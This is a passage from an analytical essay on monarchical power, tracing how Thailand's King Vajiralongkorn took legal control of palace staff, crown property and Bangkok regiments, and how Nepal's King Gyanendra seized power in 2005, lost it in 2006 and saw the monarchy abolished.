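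Even Bhumibol's personal authority weakened before he died. Thaksin's parties won valid elections in 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2011, but the army and the courts removed four of their prime ministers in less than a decade. After each removal, the same voters were expected to accept defeat, but they could refuse peacefully by voting for Thaksin's allies again. The losing side after 2006 was the country's largest bloc of voters, whereas in 1992 it had been a general with little popular support.

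Royalists made this worse by claiming the king for one side. Protesters in yellow, the colour associated with him, carried his portrait against governments that other Thais had elected. Cases under the insult law rose from 30 in 2005 to 478 in 2010, according to World Politics Review's *Courting Disaster*. These figures do not measure how many people had turned against the monarchy, since they also reflect the zeal of accusers and police, and Thaksin's party still publicly professed loyalty. They do suggest that royalists no longer trusted reverence alone to silence criticism. The king had ended the crisis of 1992 with a television broadcast, but his supporters needed military coups in 2006 and 2014, which suggests that his arbitration alone was no longer enough either.

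Bhumibol died on 13 October 2016. Many people had feared turmoil, but The Diplomat's *New King, Deep State* (2017) reports a smooth transition in which his son, Vajiralongkorn, kept Prem as president of the Privy Council. McCargo thinks most royalists transferred their loyalty to the new king, if grudgingly, because they had no alternative. Much of the network therefore passed to Vajiralongkorn, so Bhumibol's personal authority was not all that had held it together. But an arbiter also needs people who are not his allies to obey him when he rules against them. Vajiralongkorn could not inherit that obedience from his father, and he soon began to rely on statutes and direct orders instead.

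## King Vajiralongkorn's control of palace wealth, troops and law

Between 2017 and 2019 King Vajiralongkorn gained legal control of the palace's staff, its property and two infantry regiments in Bangkok. His father, Bhumibol, had more prestige and usually got his way in such matters without a statute. According to the Associated Press, that prestige gave Bhumibol the last word over the palace's agencies, although he mostly left them to the professionals who ran them.

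The timing of these changes helped Vajiralongkorn. The junta that seized power in 2014 legislated until 2019 through an assembly whose members it had chosen, so no elected politician voted on the constitutional changes, the act on palace staff or the new crown property laws.

| Matter | Who decided before | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis the constitution does not cover | In the draft that voters approved, a meeting of judges, politicians and officials | Custom decides, and the text names nobody to interpret it |
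| A regent while the king is away | The king had to appoint one | The king chooses whether to have one |
| Palace staff and security | The Prime Minister's Office, the defence ministry and the police | The king |
| Crown property | A board under the finance minister, with a director the king chose | The king |
| The 1st and 11th Infantry Regiments | The army's chain of command | The king, through the Royal Security Command |

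### Changing a constitution after the vote

In August 2016 about six in ten voters approved a draft constitution that the junta had commissioned. Bhumibol died before it took effect, so it needed Vajiralongkorn's signature. On 10 January 2017 the prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, announced that the king's office wanted "three to four issues" changed to ensure his royal powers, according to ConstitutionNet's *New Thai King seeks changes to draft constitution on royal powers* (2017). Three days later the assembly voted 228 to none, with three abstentions, to let Prayut take the draft back and change it without another referendum, according to Millennium Post's *Thailand approves changes to constitution on king powers* (2017). The public first saw the new wording on 6 April, when the king signed it.

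The most important change concerned crises that the constitution's written rules did not cover. The 2016 draft kept the old Article 7, which left such cases to custom, as Article 5, but added a procedure for deciding them. The president of the Constitutional Court would convene the prime minister, the opposition leader, the presidents of both houses and the heads of the highest courts and independent agencies, and their majority decision would bind every state body. Khaosod English's *First Look at Major Changes to the New Thai Constitution* (2017) reports that the signed version has no such meeting.

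Analysts took this as a sign of the king's power in a crisis, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In step toward stability, Thai king signs new constitution*. Their view had some basis, since in 2006 Bhumibol had in effect decided what Article 7 meant. But the text does not name the king as interpreter either, and a confident Constitutional Court could claim that role.

The changes to the rules on regents had a more immediate use, because Vajiralongkorn had spent much of the previous few years in Germany. Under the old rules, a regent had to take over his functions whenever he left the country. If he named nobody, the interim constitution then in force gave the role to the head of the Privy Council, according to the Associated Press' *Thailand approves changes to constitution on king powers* (2017). The council's head was Prem Tinsulanonda, the chief ally of Vajiralongkorn's father.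 Now the king can travel without a regent, and if he becomes incapacitated, the Privy Council must draw candidates for regent from a list he has prepared.

The third change concerned countersignature. Article 182 of the draft required a minister to sign every royal command on state affairs and made the minister responsible for it. The signed version keeps the signature requirement but drops the sentence about responsibility. According to the Bangkok Post, the sentence was cut because the article already required a minister's signature. But that requirement does not specify who is answerable for the command. Still, the king got less than some critics had feared. Before the final text appeared, an article in The Conversation had warned that he wanted to end countersignature altogether.

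These changes are good evidence of effective power, because the generals gave way on a text they had sponsored and voters had passed. In 1951 officers had carried on when Bhumibol refused to sign their constitution. By 2017 the generals could hardly do the same, because they had justified two coups as a defence of the throne. It is less clear how much they minded, since none of the changes threatened their hold on government.

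### The palace's staff

On 1 May 2017, King Vajiralongkorn gained control of the five agencies that ran the royal household and its security, Khaosod English (2017) reported. These were the Royal Household Bureau, the office of the king's private secretary, the aide-de-camp department, the court police and the Royal Security Command. They had previously answered to the Prime Minister's Office, the defence ministry and the police. The assembly had approved the bill for the transfer in April at a closed sitting. According to the Bangkok Post, officials stopped the broadcast and asked non-members to leave.

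Under this act on royal service, the king organises the agencies and appoints their staff at his pleasure. No minister directs them, but government revenue pays for them. The palace still uses the act, and in June 2026 a royal command under it moved a major general into the king's own service, according to Thairath's *Royal Command to Transfer Major General Parithat Bunnag as a Military Officer* (2026).

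### Crown property from 1936 to 2018

Thai kings ran a large investment business before the 1932 revolution. The Privy Purse, a royal office that received a share of state spending from 1890, bought land and founded companies. By 1902 it owned more than a fifth of central Bangkok. In *国王財産* ("Crown Property"), Yoshifumi Tamada (玉田) translates the laws later governments passed to divide up control of this wealth.

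The revolutionaries' government passed the first crown property law in 1936, dividing royal property into three classes. The king kept his private property and paid tax on it. Public property, such as the palaces, was for official use only. Everything else was crown property, which was exempt from tax. The finance ministry managed it with a committee chaired by its minister, and the king received the income left after expenses for his use as head of state.

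Royalists loosened these controls in February 1948, three months after the coup that drove out Pridi. Their act created the Crown Property Bureau, a separate legal entity, to manage crown property in place of the ministry. The finance minister still chaired the board, but the king appointed the other members and chose one of them as director. He could also spend the profits as he liked.

The minister's chairmanship probably meant little in practice. Somsak Jeamteerasakul, whom Tamada cites, argues that the board had never really supervised the bureau and that crown property was already close to being the king's own. The government's legal advisers decided in 1975 that the bureau was not a state agency, and in 2001 that it was. This ambiguity was useful to the palace. When Forbes magazine ranked Bhumibol as the world's richest monarch, the bureau replied in 2010 that the assets belonged to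 the state, not the king.

The act of July 2017 ended the minister's role. The king now appoints the whole board and can dismiss any member. He may manage all royal property as he sees fit or entrust it to anyone he chooses. The act also made the palaces crown property. The Nation's *New law issued to regulate Royal family assets* reports the official reason, which was that the king needed to spend royal assets in performing his duties. The day after the act appeared, the king made an air force officer, Satitpong Sukvimol, chairman. In March 2018 Satitpong also replaced the director-general, who had held the post since 1987.

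In June 2018 the bureau announced that it would hold its assets in the king's name, because he wanted them taxed like other people's property and the bureau itself was exempt. This only partly explains the change, since the assembly could have taxed the bureau instead. Another act followed later that year. FAO's *Crown Property Management Act B.E. 2561* (2018), a summary in a legal database, describes it as separating the king's personal property from the property of the monarchy but giving him full discretion over both.

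The bureau began transferring shares to the king before the June announcement. In October 2017 it transferred 113 million Siam Commercial Bank shares, 3.3 percent of the company, to the king's name. They were worth more than $500 million and made up about 15 percent of the bureau's holding in the bank. In March 2018 he acquired about 9 million shares in Siam Cement, or 2 to 3 percent of the bureau's stake there. The June announcement covered the rest. Together, the stakes in the two companies were worth over $7 billion, according to The National (2018).

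The bureau said that the king's name on the shareholder register would strengthen confidence in both firms, but their share prices fell at first. Siam Cement's shares fell from 434 to 404 baht in the week after the announcement, and the bank's fell from 137.5 to 117.5 baht in two weeks. The whole market was falling, but Tamada finds that the royal companies' shares fell more.

### Why estimates run from $30 billion to $60 billion

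Forbes put the bureau's holdings at about $30 billion in the early 2010s. The economic historian Porphant Ouyyanont estimated more than $40 billion in 2014, and DW's *Thai royal wealth now in king's hands* (2018) gives a range of $30 billion to $60 billion. The listed shares have public prices, so most of the disagreement must be about the value of the land.

Porphant found that the bureau owned about 14 square kilometres of land in Bangkok, worth 989 billion baht at 2014 prices, or roughly $30 billion. It owned another 50 square kilometres in the provinces, which he could not price. The Bangkok land and the shares together come close to his figure of $40 billion.

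That figure depends on what the land would fetch. In 2016 the bureau's director said that the bureau rented out 93 percent of its land below the market rate, mostly to small tenants and government offices. Halving the value of the Bangkok land to allow for these leases would take about $15 billion off the total. A rise in Bangkok land prices or a high value for the provincial land would raise it. The palace publishes no accounts that could narrow the range, and the law against insulting the monarch makes it risky for Thai journalists to investigate.

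### Two regiments in the capital

On 30 September 2019 the government published an emergency decree that moved the 1st and 11th Infantry Regiments, with their personnel and budgets, to the Royal Security Command, which the king heads with Queen Suthida as deputy. The king was already commander-in-chief in name, but orders to these units had gone through the army. Prime Minister Prayut signed the decree under Article 172 of the constitution, which is for emergencies, but Reuters' *Thailand's king takes personal control of two key army units* notes that the decree did not specify an emergency.

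Both regiments are based in Bangkok, which matters more than their size. Soldiers have carried out thirteen successful coups since 1932. To succeed, they have to seize government offices and broadcasters before ministers can organise against them. Infantry already in the capital can do this overnight, while troops from the provinces have to travel, and word may get out before they arrive. The barracks can also serve as neutral ground for politicians under military pressure. Prachatai English reports that talks held at the 1st Infantry Regiment produced a new government in 2008.

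The transfer means that army commanders can no longer order these troops to join a coup, and anyone planning one must consider how the king's soldiers would respond. Vajiralongkorn commands these units directly, whereas Bhumibol could influence a contest between generals only through officers who chose to follow him.

This makes a coup against the king's wishes harder, but it does not give him control of the army. A former officer told Prachatai English that the two regiments might have 2,000 to 3,000 men between them. In 1981 the Young Turks held the capital but lost to the rest of the army.

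The king's influence over other soldiers is less direct. In August 2019 the army announced that 100 "prototype soldiers" would train recruits around the country after ten weeks with the king's bodyguard. Soldiers and police had already adopted a haircut and a salute that followed royal guidelines. Following such rules shows obedience in small matters and perhaps builds it, but nobody has tested whether these soldiers and police would follow the king against their own commanders.

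### The protests of 2020

The decree was the first of these changes that an elected house voted on. The House approved it by a wide majority in October 2019, though seventy members of Future Forward, a new progressive party, voted against it. The following February, the Constitutional Court dissolved Future Forward over a loan from its leader, not over the decree. The dissolution angered many of the party's young voters, and students began to protest. Most of the party's remaining members of parliament regrouped as the Move Forward Party.

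On 3 August 2020 Arnon Nampa, a human rights lawyer, dressed as Harry Potter for a protest and called for open debate on the monarchy. According to Antena 3's *Avocatul thailandez care a criticat monarhia îmbrăcat în Harry Potter* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, he criticised the king's personal control of crown wealth and of important army units. People had previously discussed these subjects in whispers.

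A week later students at Thammasat University read out ten demands:

1. Let parliament examine wrongdoing by the king.
2. Repeal the lèse-majesté law and grant an amnesty to those prosecuted under it.
3. Repeal the 2018 crown property act and return crown property to the finance ministry.
4. Cut the palace's budget in line with the economy.
5. Abolish the royal offices and move necessary units, such as the Royal Security Command, to other agencies.
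6. Stop donations to and from royal charities.
7. End the king's public expression of political opinions.
8. Stop one-sided publicity for the monarchy.
9. Investigate the killings of its critics.
10. Bar the king from endorsing another coup.

The students did not ask for a republic, and several of their demands would have restored something like the position before 2017. Such demands were new at a public rally in Thailand. Because the 2020 dispute was about the king himself, it was very hard for Vajiralongkorn to act as his father had in 1992, when the dispute was about a prime minister.

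In November 2020 protesters, about 2,000 by prosecutors' later estimate, gathered outside the barracks of the 11th Infantry Regiment. In February 2026 a Bangkok court sentenced Arnon and three others to two years and eight months each for that rally. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Thailand: Free Speech Activists Get 32-Month Sentences*, reports that the court also convicted one of them, Pimsiri Petchnamrob, for quoting a United Nations expert who thought the lèse-majesté law had no place in a democracy. Another conviction in October 2026 brought Arnon's total sentence to more than 34 years.

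### How the courts closed the question

The Constitutional Court ruled in November 2021 that Arnon and two other protest leaders had aimed to overthrow Thailand's system of government with the king as head of state. It ordered them and their allies to stop. The remaining route to reform was through parliament. Earlier that year, 44 of Move Forward's members had signed a bill to soften the lèse-majesté law, and the party campaigned on the issue in 2023. It won more seats than any other party, but its opponents kept it out of government.

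In January 2024 the same court found that the campaign to amend the law was an attempt to undermine the system. In August it dissolved Move Forward and banned its leaders from politics. The party had proposed changing one section of the criminal code through the ordinary legislative process. The court treated the king's protection from insult as so close to the constitution's foundation that a campaign to reduce it amounted to an attack on the state.

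The National Anti-Corruption Commission accuses the 44 signatories of a serious breach of ethics. They now face trial in the Supreme Court and could be banned from office for life. In April 2026 the court let the ten who still sat in parliament keep working but barred them from expressing opinions on the law, according to Thailand News' *Supreme Court Spares People’s Party Leader and 10 MPs from Suspension* (2026). The commission's first witness conceded that no law makes it an offence to propose legislation, according to *Courts against reform* (2026) by the campaigning blog Political Prisoners in Thailand. The judges plan to finish the hearings by March 2027, Spring News' *โค้งสำคัญคดี 44 สส.ก้าวไกล* (2026) reports.

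### The lèse-majesté law

Section 112 of Thailand's criminal code sets a prison term of three to fifteen years for anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, the queen, the heir apparent or the regent. Thailand has punished insults to the king since before 1932, but the present penalties date from October 1976, when the junta that took power after the Thammasat massacre raised the maximum from seven years and set the minimum. Any person may file a complaint, so royalists can start a case without instruction from the palace.

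The authorities largely stopped using section 112 for about three years before the protests. Prayut said in June 2020 that the king had asked for this. If so, the pause is one of the clearest signs of Vajiralongkorn's informal power, since prosecutors largely stopped enforcing a criminal law at his request. Prosecutions resumed in November 2020, after protesters had openly criticised him for months.

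*The unsayable* (2026), a report by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), counts at least 461 people prosecuted between the coup of May 2014 and July 2026. Courts sent at least 199 of them to prison. Twenty-nine were in custody in July 2026, twelve still awaiting trial or an appeal. Since 2024 judges have refused about nine in ten requests for bail, so defendants may spend a long time in prison before a final verdict. Other reports give totals just under 300 because they count only from 2020.

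Prison sentences can be very long because courts add up the terms for separate posts. In February 2026 a court sentenced a man living in exile to 30 years for ten messages, in addition to an earlier 20-year sentence, according to Sofokleous10's *Κάθειρξη 50 ετών σε άνδρα στην Ταϊλάνδη* (2026), citing Agence France-Presse. The king can shorten such sentences by pardon. Anchan Preelert, a former civil servant sentenced to 43 years, left prison under a pardon in August 2025 after almost eight years.

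Judges have disagreed about how broadly section 112 applies. In October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a two-year sentence for a tweet about King Bhumibol, posted after his death, according to Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Another dead king 112 conviction* (2026). The following month a provincial court dismissed a charge over a protest salute in front of Princess Sirindhorn, the king's sister, partly because section 112 does not protect her. People cannot know in advance how a judge will interpret the law, and this uncertainty probably silences more of them than the convictions alone would.

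### Elections and constitutional reform in 2026

The People's Party, Move Forward's successor, led the opinion polls before the general election of 8 February 2026 but came second to Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul's conservative Bhumjaithai Party, which formed a coalition with more than 290 of the 500 seats. Reform of section 112 was not a campaign issue. The result is weak evidence of what voters think of the law, because after 2024 a party that promised to change it would have risked dissolution.

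On the same day, voters backed writing a new constitution. With 94 percent of polling stations counted, 60 percent had voted yes and 32 percent no, according to AsiaOne's *What happens after Thailand voted to scrap its constitution*. Two more referendums must follow, one on the procedure and one on the finished text. Bhumjaithai supports a new constitution as long as the provisions on the monarchy stay the same.

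In December 2025 a parliamentary committee proposed a drafting procedure that would have required the first two chapters of the present constitution to be copied unchanged. Khaosod's *ประธานกมธ. ยันแก้รธน.ปลดล็อกอำนาจประชาชน* (2025) reports that the committee's chairman, who presented the plan, came from the People's Party. The attempt stalled, but a similar rule in a later plan would protect most of what the palace obtained in 2017. Those two chapters contain Article 5 and the articles on regents, which the palace had rewritten after the last referendum. Of the palace's changes, only the one to countersignature, which is in a different chapter, would be open to debate.

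The parties still disagree about who should write the text. In May 2026 Bhumjaithai proposed a 100-member assembly that the two houses of parliament would select. Campaigners petitioned in June for a fully elected one, according to Thai Examiner's *Civil society groups launch move to push a public amendment option* (2026). That month three Constitutional Court judges told members of parliament that voters could elect the whole assembly but not the drafting committee, Prachatai's *ตุลาการศาล รธน. ชี้ ปชช.เลือกตั้ง สสร.ได้ 100%* (2026) reports. In September progressive groups were still campaigning for a new text.

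Prosecutions also reached sitting politicians. On 23 November 2026 an appeals court upheld the royal defamation conviction of Rukchanok Srinork, a People's Party member of parliament, for a 2021 post, but cut her sentence from six years to three. The court granted her bail, without which she would have lost her seat immediately (Saksornchai, 2026, *Thai court upholds royal defamation conviction for opposition lawmaker*). She plans to appeal to the Supreme Court.

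### Strength, or a substitute for prestige

The powers Vajiralongkorn took suggest that he did not trust others to look after his interests. He secured control of his guards, money and household, and protected his position during trips abroad. Most of these changes reduced the influence of people who were supposed to be on his side, including privy councillors, generals and his father's managers. His father, Bhumibol, had not needed to remove such people because they deferred to him anyway. In 2017 the Associated Press judged that Vajiralongkorn had not earned the same respect as his father and was eager to secure his authority.

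Vajiralongkorn must already have been powerful to obtain all this. The generals gave him the constitutional changes within days and later handed him combat troops in the capital. He could also still get his way simply by stating his wishes. In February 2019 a party nominated his sister Ubolratana for prime minister. He issued a statement that cited the constitution and called the nomination inappropriate, and the party accepted it the next day without a court having to enforce it.

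Both interpretations are partly right, because they concern different people. Vajiralongkorn had strong influence over generals and conservative politicians, who had based their own claim to rule on loyalty to the throne. He had much less over the young Thais who protested in 2020. His control of regiments and shares could not make them respect him, so the state relied on judges and section 112 against them.

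His gains also differ in kind from those of Liechtenstein's Prince, who can block a law or dismiss a government. Apart from the opening in Article 5, the Thai changes mostly freed the palace from ministers' control without giving it power over them. They don't entitle the king to choose a prime minister, but they make it harder for a hostile government to put pressure on the palace, as Phibun's did in the 1950s.

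Vajiralongkorn meets the test for a recovery, though on narrower grounds than his father. He changed a constitution that voters had approved and kept the regiments and the property despite open opposition. His gains may also last longer than his father's. Much of Bhumibol's authority ended when he died, but the next king will inherit the troops, the staff and the shares without having to earn reverence. A later parliament could try to repeal the acts, but after the rulings of 2021 and 2024, any party that campaigned for this would risk dissolution.

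## King Gyanendra's takeover in Nepal and its collapse

King Gyanendra of Nepal took over the government in February 2005, with the army behind him. King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand also had the army's support, but he strengthened the palace and left most of the governing to generals and politicians. Gyanendra held power for less than fifteen months, and two years after he gave it up, Nepal abolished the monarchy. He had precedents in his family, since his grandfather had recovered the throne's power in 1951 and his father had greatly enlarged it in 1960.

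### Figureheads and rulers before 1990

The Shah dynasty created the kingdom of Nepal in the eighteenth century but lost control of it in 1846, when Jang Bahadur carried out a massacre at the palace and founded a line of hereditary prime ministers, the Ranas. They ruled in the king's name for a century, largely to enrich themselves (Vanaik 2008, *The New Himalayan Republic*). Britain, which recruited Gurkha soldiers from Nepal, was content to let them.

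King Tribhuvan escaped from this arrangement with the help of newly independent India and an exiled party, the Nepali Congress. In November 1950 he took refuge in the Indian embassy and then flew to Delhi, while the party took up arms against the Rana government. The Ranas gave in the following February. The settlement restored the king's powers and required the Ranas and the Nepali Congress to govern together until an elected assembly could write a constitution. Nepal did not elect such an assembly until 2008.

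The Nepali case that best fits the definition of a recovery is 1951. Tribhuvan had been a figurehead since 1911, but after 1951 he and his son Mahendra appointed and dismissed prime ministers themselves. The constitution Mahendra issued in 1959, a week before the first general election, reserved the greatest powers for the king.

The Nepali Congress won two-thirds of the seats in that election. Its leader, B. P. Koirala, became prime minister and began mild redistribution of wealth, including some land reform, which alarmed large landowners. On 15 December 1960 Mahendra used his emergency powers to dissolve parliament, arrest Koirala and ban all political parties. Mahendra had never been a ceremonial king, so he was removing a rival rather than regaining lost power.

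Mahendra replaced parties with the Panchayat system, a pyramid of village, district and zonal councils that indirectly elected a national assembly, which could only advise the king. His son Birendra inherited the system in 1972 and kept it until the spring of 1990, when mass protests forced him to lift the ban on parties. A new constitution that November vested sovereignty in the people.

Sources disagree about how much power the 1990 constitution left the king. Nilamber Acharya, the law minister at the time, maintains in Himal Southasian's *People's movement 2005-06* that the king had discretion only over the succession and the palace staff. According to Acharya, the king needed the cabinet's recommendation to declare an emergency, dissolve parliament or issue special orders, and the army answered to the government. *Nepal's Royal Coup* (2005), by the International Crisis Group, which studies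 armed conflicts, describes the text as much looser. It notes that the king kept more power over the military than constitutional monarchs usually have, and that Birendra tended to interfere from inside the palace. The group's *Nepal* (2006) says the army in fact stayed under royal control. Birendra was therefore ceremonial in most matters, but not in his control of the army, which was hardly noticeable while the soldiers stayed in their barracks.

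### The steps to direct rule

On 1 June 2001 Crown Prince Dipendra killed King Birendra and eight other members of the royal family. Birendra's brother Gyanendra became king. According to *Royal regime change in Nepal*, a mid-2005 editorial in Himal Southasian, Gyanendra had no experience of government but soon said he meant to be a more active king than his brother.

He also inherited a civil war that began in 1996, when the Communist Party of Nepal (Maoist) started a revolt in the country's mid-west. Politicians in the capital, Kathmandu, took little notice until violent police operations spread the conflict. The army joined the fighting in 2001. By January 2005 a Nepali human rights organisation had counted 10,985 dead, of whom state forces had killed 7,175 and the Maoists 3,810.

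The war with the Maoists gave Gyanendra his first chance to take power. In May 2002 the prime minister, Sher Bahadur Deuba, asked him to dissolve parliament and call an election. The Maoists said they would mobilise against the vote, so Deuba asked the king to postpone it by a year. On 4 October the king dismissed him as incompetent, took executive power and appointed a royalist as prime minister.

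Gyanendra relied on Article 127 of the constitution, which let the king issue "necessary orders" to remove any difficulty in carrying the constitution out. The article required him to lay these orders before parliament, but there was no parliament, and he came to treat the article as an unlimited licence to make law by decree. Acharya reads the article as also requiring the cabinet's recommendation, but the king had just dismissed the cabinet. Like Thailand's Article 7, the clause covered situations its drafters had not foreseen, and it became dangerous once those meant to check its use were gone.

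Over the next two years Gyanendra appointed two royalist prime ministers in turn, then reappointed Deuba, this time to lead a coalition. The Maoists refused to negotiate with Deuba. In September 2004 their chairman, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, known as Prachanda, told the prime minister to prove that he had full authority or let his "masters behind the curtain" negotiate instead. In December the king suggested he might take executive power himself, and foreign governments firmly warned him not to.

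Gyanendra took power on 1 February 2005. A small group of palace and army officials had planned the takeover. Early in the morning the security forces began to detain party leaders, including some with past links to the palace. At ten o'clock state television and radio broadcast the king's announcement that he had dismissed Prime Minister Deuba, and within an hour the telephones and the internet stopped working. The shutdown kept the operation quiet and prevented the parties from calling out their members while the troops took up position. Landlines came back a week later.

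Soldiers occupied every media outlet, and the palace summoned newspaper editors to tell them it would censor everything they printed. Two days later the only Nepali political website still working belonged to the Maoists. Gyanendra declared a state of emergency and suspended rights including free expression, assembly and legal remedy. He appointed a council of ten ministers, with no prime minister, and chaired it himself. He promised to return the country to its people within three years.

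At first the takeover worked. Several hundred politicians and student leaders were in detention, Kathmandu was calm, and the only demonstration there was a small one supporting the king. Many people were tired of the parties and did not care what happened to them. Gyanendra had removed a government that wanted to stay in office and silenced its supporters, so he clearly held effective power by then, though not for long.

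### A year without results

Gyanendra had said that the security forces would end the insurgency, but the killing increased. According to International Crisis Group's *Nepal* (2005), the conflict killed 1,574 people between January and June 2005. In August the Maoists overran an army base in the remote district of Kalikot, killed more than 40 soldiers and captured more than 50. The army mostly stayed on the defensive, and many of its troops were busy watching politicians and journalists. The army's main suppliers, India, the United States and Britain, had also stopped their military aid after the takeover.

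Himal Southasian reported in an editorial that the rebels had spread from fewer than 15 districts to more than 70 since October 2002, although they held none of the 75 district headquarters and could not have beaten the army in conventional battle. Some of that growth would probably have happened under any government, since the revolt was already spreading when Gyanendra became king. But it left him without peace, the one achievement that could have justified his rule. The editorial remarked that Nepalis would have forgiven the coup if he had ended the war.

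He did not govern well in other respects either. In March 2004 he ordered regional offices to move from Nepalgunj, in the plains, to Surkhet, in the hills. When he visited again in August 2005, he found that nobody had obeyed. He gave the officials three months to move, but they stayed, according to the International Crisis Group's *Is History Repeating Itself in Nepal?* (2006). His ministers had carried out almost none of the 21-point plan they announced after the takeover.

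Gyanendra's campaign against corruption did him more harm than good. A royal commission convicted Deuba over a contract for a water project, although the Asian Development Bank, which backed the project, had investigated and found no wrongdoing. The most outspoken member of the king's cabinet, Tulsi Giri, was on a state bank's list of wilful loan defaulters.

The palace put more effort into rebuilding the Panchayat system. It brought back zonal commissioners who answered to the king, replaced the elected heads of district committees with its own appointees and banned civil service unions. The education ministry required photographs of the royal family in every school textbook. These measures showed the parties that Gyanendra did not intend to share power with them again.

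### How the king united his opponents

Until 2005 the political parties and the Maoists had been enemies. The rebels had taken up arms against an elected government, and each side had reason to seek the king's help against the other. Days after the takeover, the International Crisis Group warned that the king's move might lead them to join forces.

The Maoist leaders were also coming to accept that they could not win power by force alone, or keep it if they did. In May 2005 several of them were in Delhi, where India tacitly allowed them to pursue talks with the parties. On 3 September they declared a three-month ceasefire, which the government did not reciprocate. On 22 November the rebels and seven parliamentary parties announced a twelve-point understanding.

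The Maoists committed to multiparty competition, civil rights and the rule of law. The parties accepted the rebels' central demand, an elected assembly to write a new constitution. The two sides left open how to set up the assembly, because the parties wanted to restore the 1999 parliament first and the Maoists wanted a round-table conference and an interim government. They also left open the future of the monarchy, without requiring a republic, so Gyanendra could still have tried to join the settlement.

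Gyanendra held municipal elections in February 2006 to show that he was restoring democracy. All the major parties, including royalist ones, boycotted them. A retired general who served as the king's honorary aide-de-camp told a journalist that the vote would go ahead "irrespective of how many people die".

The parties had planned a mass rally in Kathmandu for 20 January. The day before, the government detained most of their leaders, cut the telephones again and imposed a curfew, and the rally failed. The Maoists had killed fourteen policemen in attacks on police posts at the edge of the capital a few days earlier, which made the crackdown easier to justify. The parties and the Maoists, who were new allies, had not coordinated their plans, and the parties were too weak to draw mass crowds by themselves.

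Foreign pressure had meanwhile won limited concessions from the royal government, which depended heavily on aid. In a letter written after the takeover, the International Crisis Group said that the suspension of military aid and the cancellation of some budget support had made the king reconsider some of his actions. He lifted the emergency and announced the municipal elections, but the palace kept all the power.

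### The uprising of April 2006

In April the parties and the Maoists tried again, this time with a plan. The parties called a four-day general strike from 6 April, though they doubted it would last that long. Their leaders went into hiding in advance, so arrests did less damage than in January. The Maoists declared a ceasefire in the Kathmandu valley, blocked the roads into it and sent hundreds of unarmed activists to join the crowds. Some of the activists carried the parties' flags while encouraging people to shout for a republic.

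The strike lasted nineteen days. Most of those who took part were neither party workers nor Maoists, according to the International Crisis Group, whose staff watched the protests and interviewed people on several sides. Lawyers and journalists joined first, then doctors, teachers, film stars and shopkeepers. Taxi drivers, who normally complain about strikes, supported this one. Civil servants also joined, which Nepalis had thought impossible. Staff shut the national bank almost completely, and senior home ministry officials stopped work in protest at the violence their own ministry was responsible for. Relatives of soldiers and police marched in public.

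The government responded with curfews, which probably helped its opponents. People can blame strikers for the shortages a strike causes, but a curfew also stops people from working and shopping, and everybody knows the government imposed it. The curfews disrupted the government's own administration too, because officials who could not easily get to their offices began staying at home.

The government had ordered its forces to avoid killing, especially in the capital, and they often showed restraint. But on 11 April police fired on unarmed demonstrators from a senior officer's house in Gongabu, on Kathmandu's ring road, and a newspaper photographer captured a pistol being fired from the building. On 20 April security forces killed three protesters at Kalanki, also on the ring road. Across the country, eighteen people are known to have died because of the violence, and about 6,000 were injured.

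The king spent about two months at his lakeside palace in Pokhara before and during the first part of the uprising, reportedly on his astrologer's advice. His new year's message on 14 April did not mention the protests. On 21 April he appeared on television, offered to return executive power to the people and invited the seven parties to name a prime minister.

The parties refused, with good reason. The offer did not include a constituent assembly, a restored parliament or control over the army, and it did not rule out further use of Article 127. A new prime minister would have held office on the same terms as those Gyanendra had appointed and dismissed since 2002. Deuba, whom he had dismissed twice and later imprisoned, could tell the others from experience how little security those terms gave.

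India, China, the United States and Britain welcomed the offer, and European envoys went to a party meeting to urge acceptance. But the protesters rejected it, and on 22 April they broke through the curfew into the city in greater numbers than ever. A Western military expert estimated one procession at 200,000 to 300,000 people. The organisers planned to encircle the capital on 25 April.

The army did not abandon the king. On the 22nd its best troops still held the centre of Kathmandu, and the Maoists fully expected him to order a massacre. But he lacked a functioning government because ministers were in hiding. His home minister, Kamal Thapa, had slipped away from his police escort during the king's broadcast, and the army had to find him and bring him to its headquarters to sign curfew orders.

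Late on 24 April, Gyanendra gave way. In a text the parties had approved beforehand, he accepted that sovereignty belonged to the people, restored the parliament dissolved in 2002 and invited the parties to carry out their own plan.

### From surrender to abolition

On 18 May 2006 the restored House ended Nepal's status as a Hindu kingdom (Nepal News, *The movement that ended tyranny and violence*, 2026) and took command of the army away from the king. He had governed through the army, and without it he could no longer threaten to reverse anything the House did.

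The monarchy might still have survived in a ceremonial form. The new prime minister, Girija Prasad Koirala, whose brother Mahendra had arrested in 1960, favoured this. Opinion polls had also consistently found wide support for a constitutional monarch. In May 2006 the International Crisis Group thought a constituent assembly had become the king's best option, because it would not meet for months and tempers might cool by then.

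The Maoists joined the interim government in April 2007 but left it in September, demanding a fully proportional election and the immediate declaration of a republic. On 23 December the interim parliament agreed to a republic. The constituent assembly elected in April 2008 carried out the decision in May, and Gyanendra left the palace. He said that he respected the people's verdict and would stay in the country. By then others also wanted him gone, but without Maoist pressure a cautious leadership might well have kept a powerless king.

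### 1960 and 2005 compared

People close to the palace told the International Crisis Group that Gyanendra was nostalgic for the kind of government his father had created. His officials and methods came largely from that period. Both kings began their takeovers by arresting politicians and claiming to save the country from them, but the circumstances differed.

| | Mahendra, 1960 | Gyanendra, 2005 |
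|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A constitution that gave the king wide powers | A vague clause, and emergency powers that required the cabinet's advice |
| Government removed | Elected, with two-thirds of the seats | Appointed by the king, with no parliament behind it |
| Who stood to gain | Landowners who feared reform, and the palace | Army commanders and former Panchayat officials |
| Opponents | Mainly the Nepali Congress | Seven parties and a nationwide insurgency |
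| How long it lasted | Until 1990 | Less than fifteen months |

Gyanendra had a weaker prime minister to remove than Mahendra did. Mahendra overthrew one who had recently won a landslide, while Deuba had no parliament and little public support. The indifference in Kathmandu in February 2005 suggests that few people would have protested on the parties' behalf. Gyanendra's difficulties came after the takeover, when he had to govern.

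By 2005 Nepalis had lived with parties, newspapers and local councils for over a decade, whereas in 1960 most had never known elected government for more than a year or two. Half the population was under 25 and remembered the Panchayat years only from childhood, if at all. During the uprising, hourly news on private radio stations partly made up for the loss of mobile phone service. A television channel showed a critically injured protester next to pictures of the king receiving an Indian envoy in his palace, and people talked about it everywhere.

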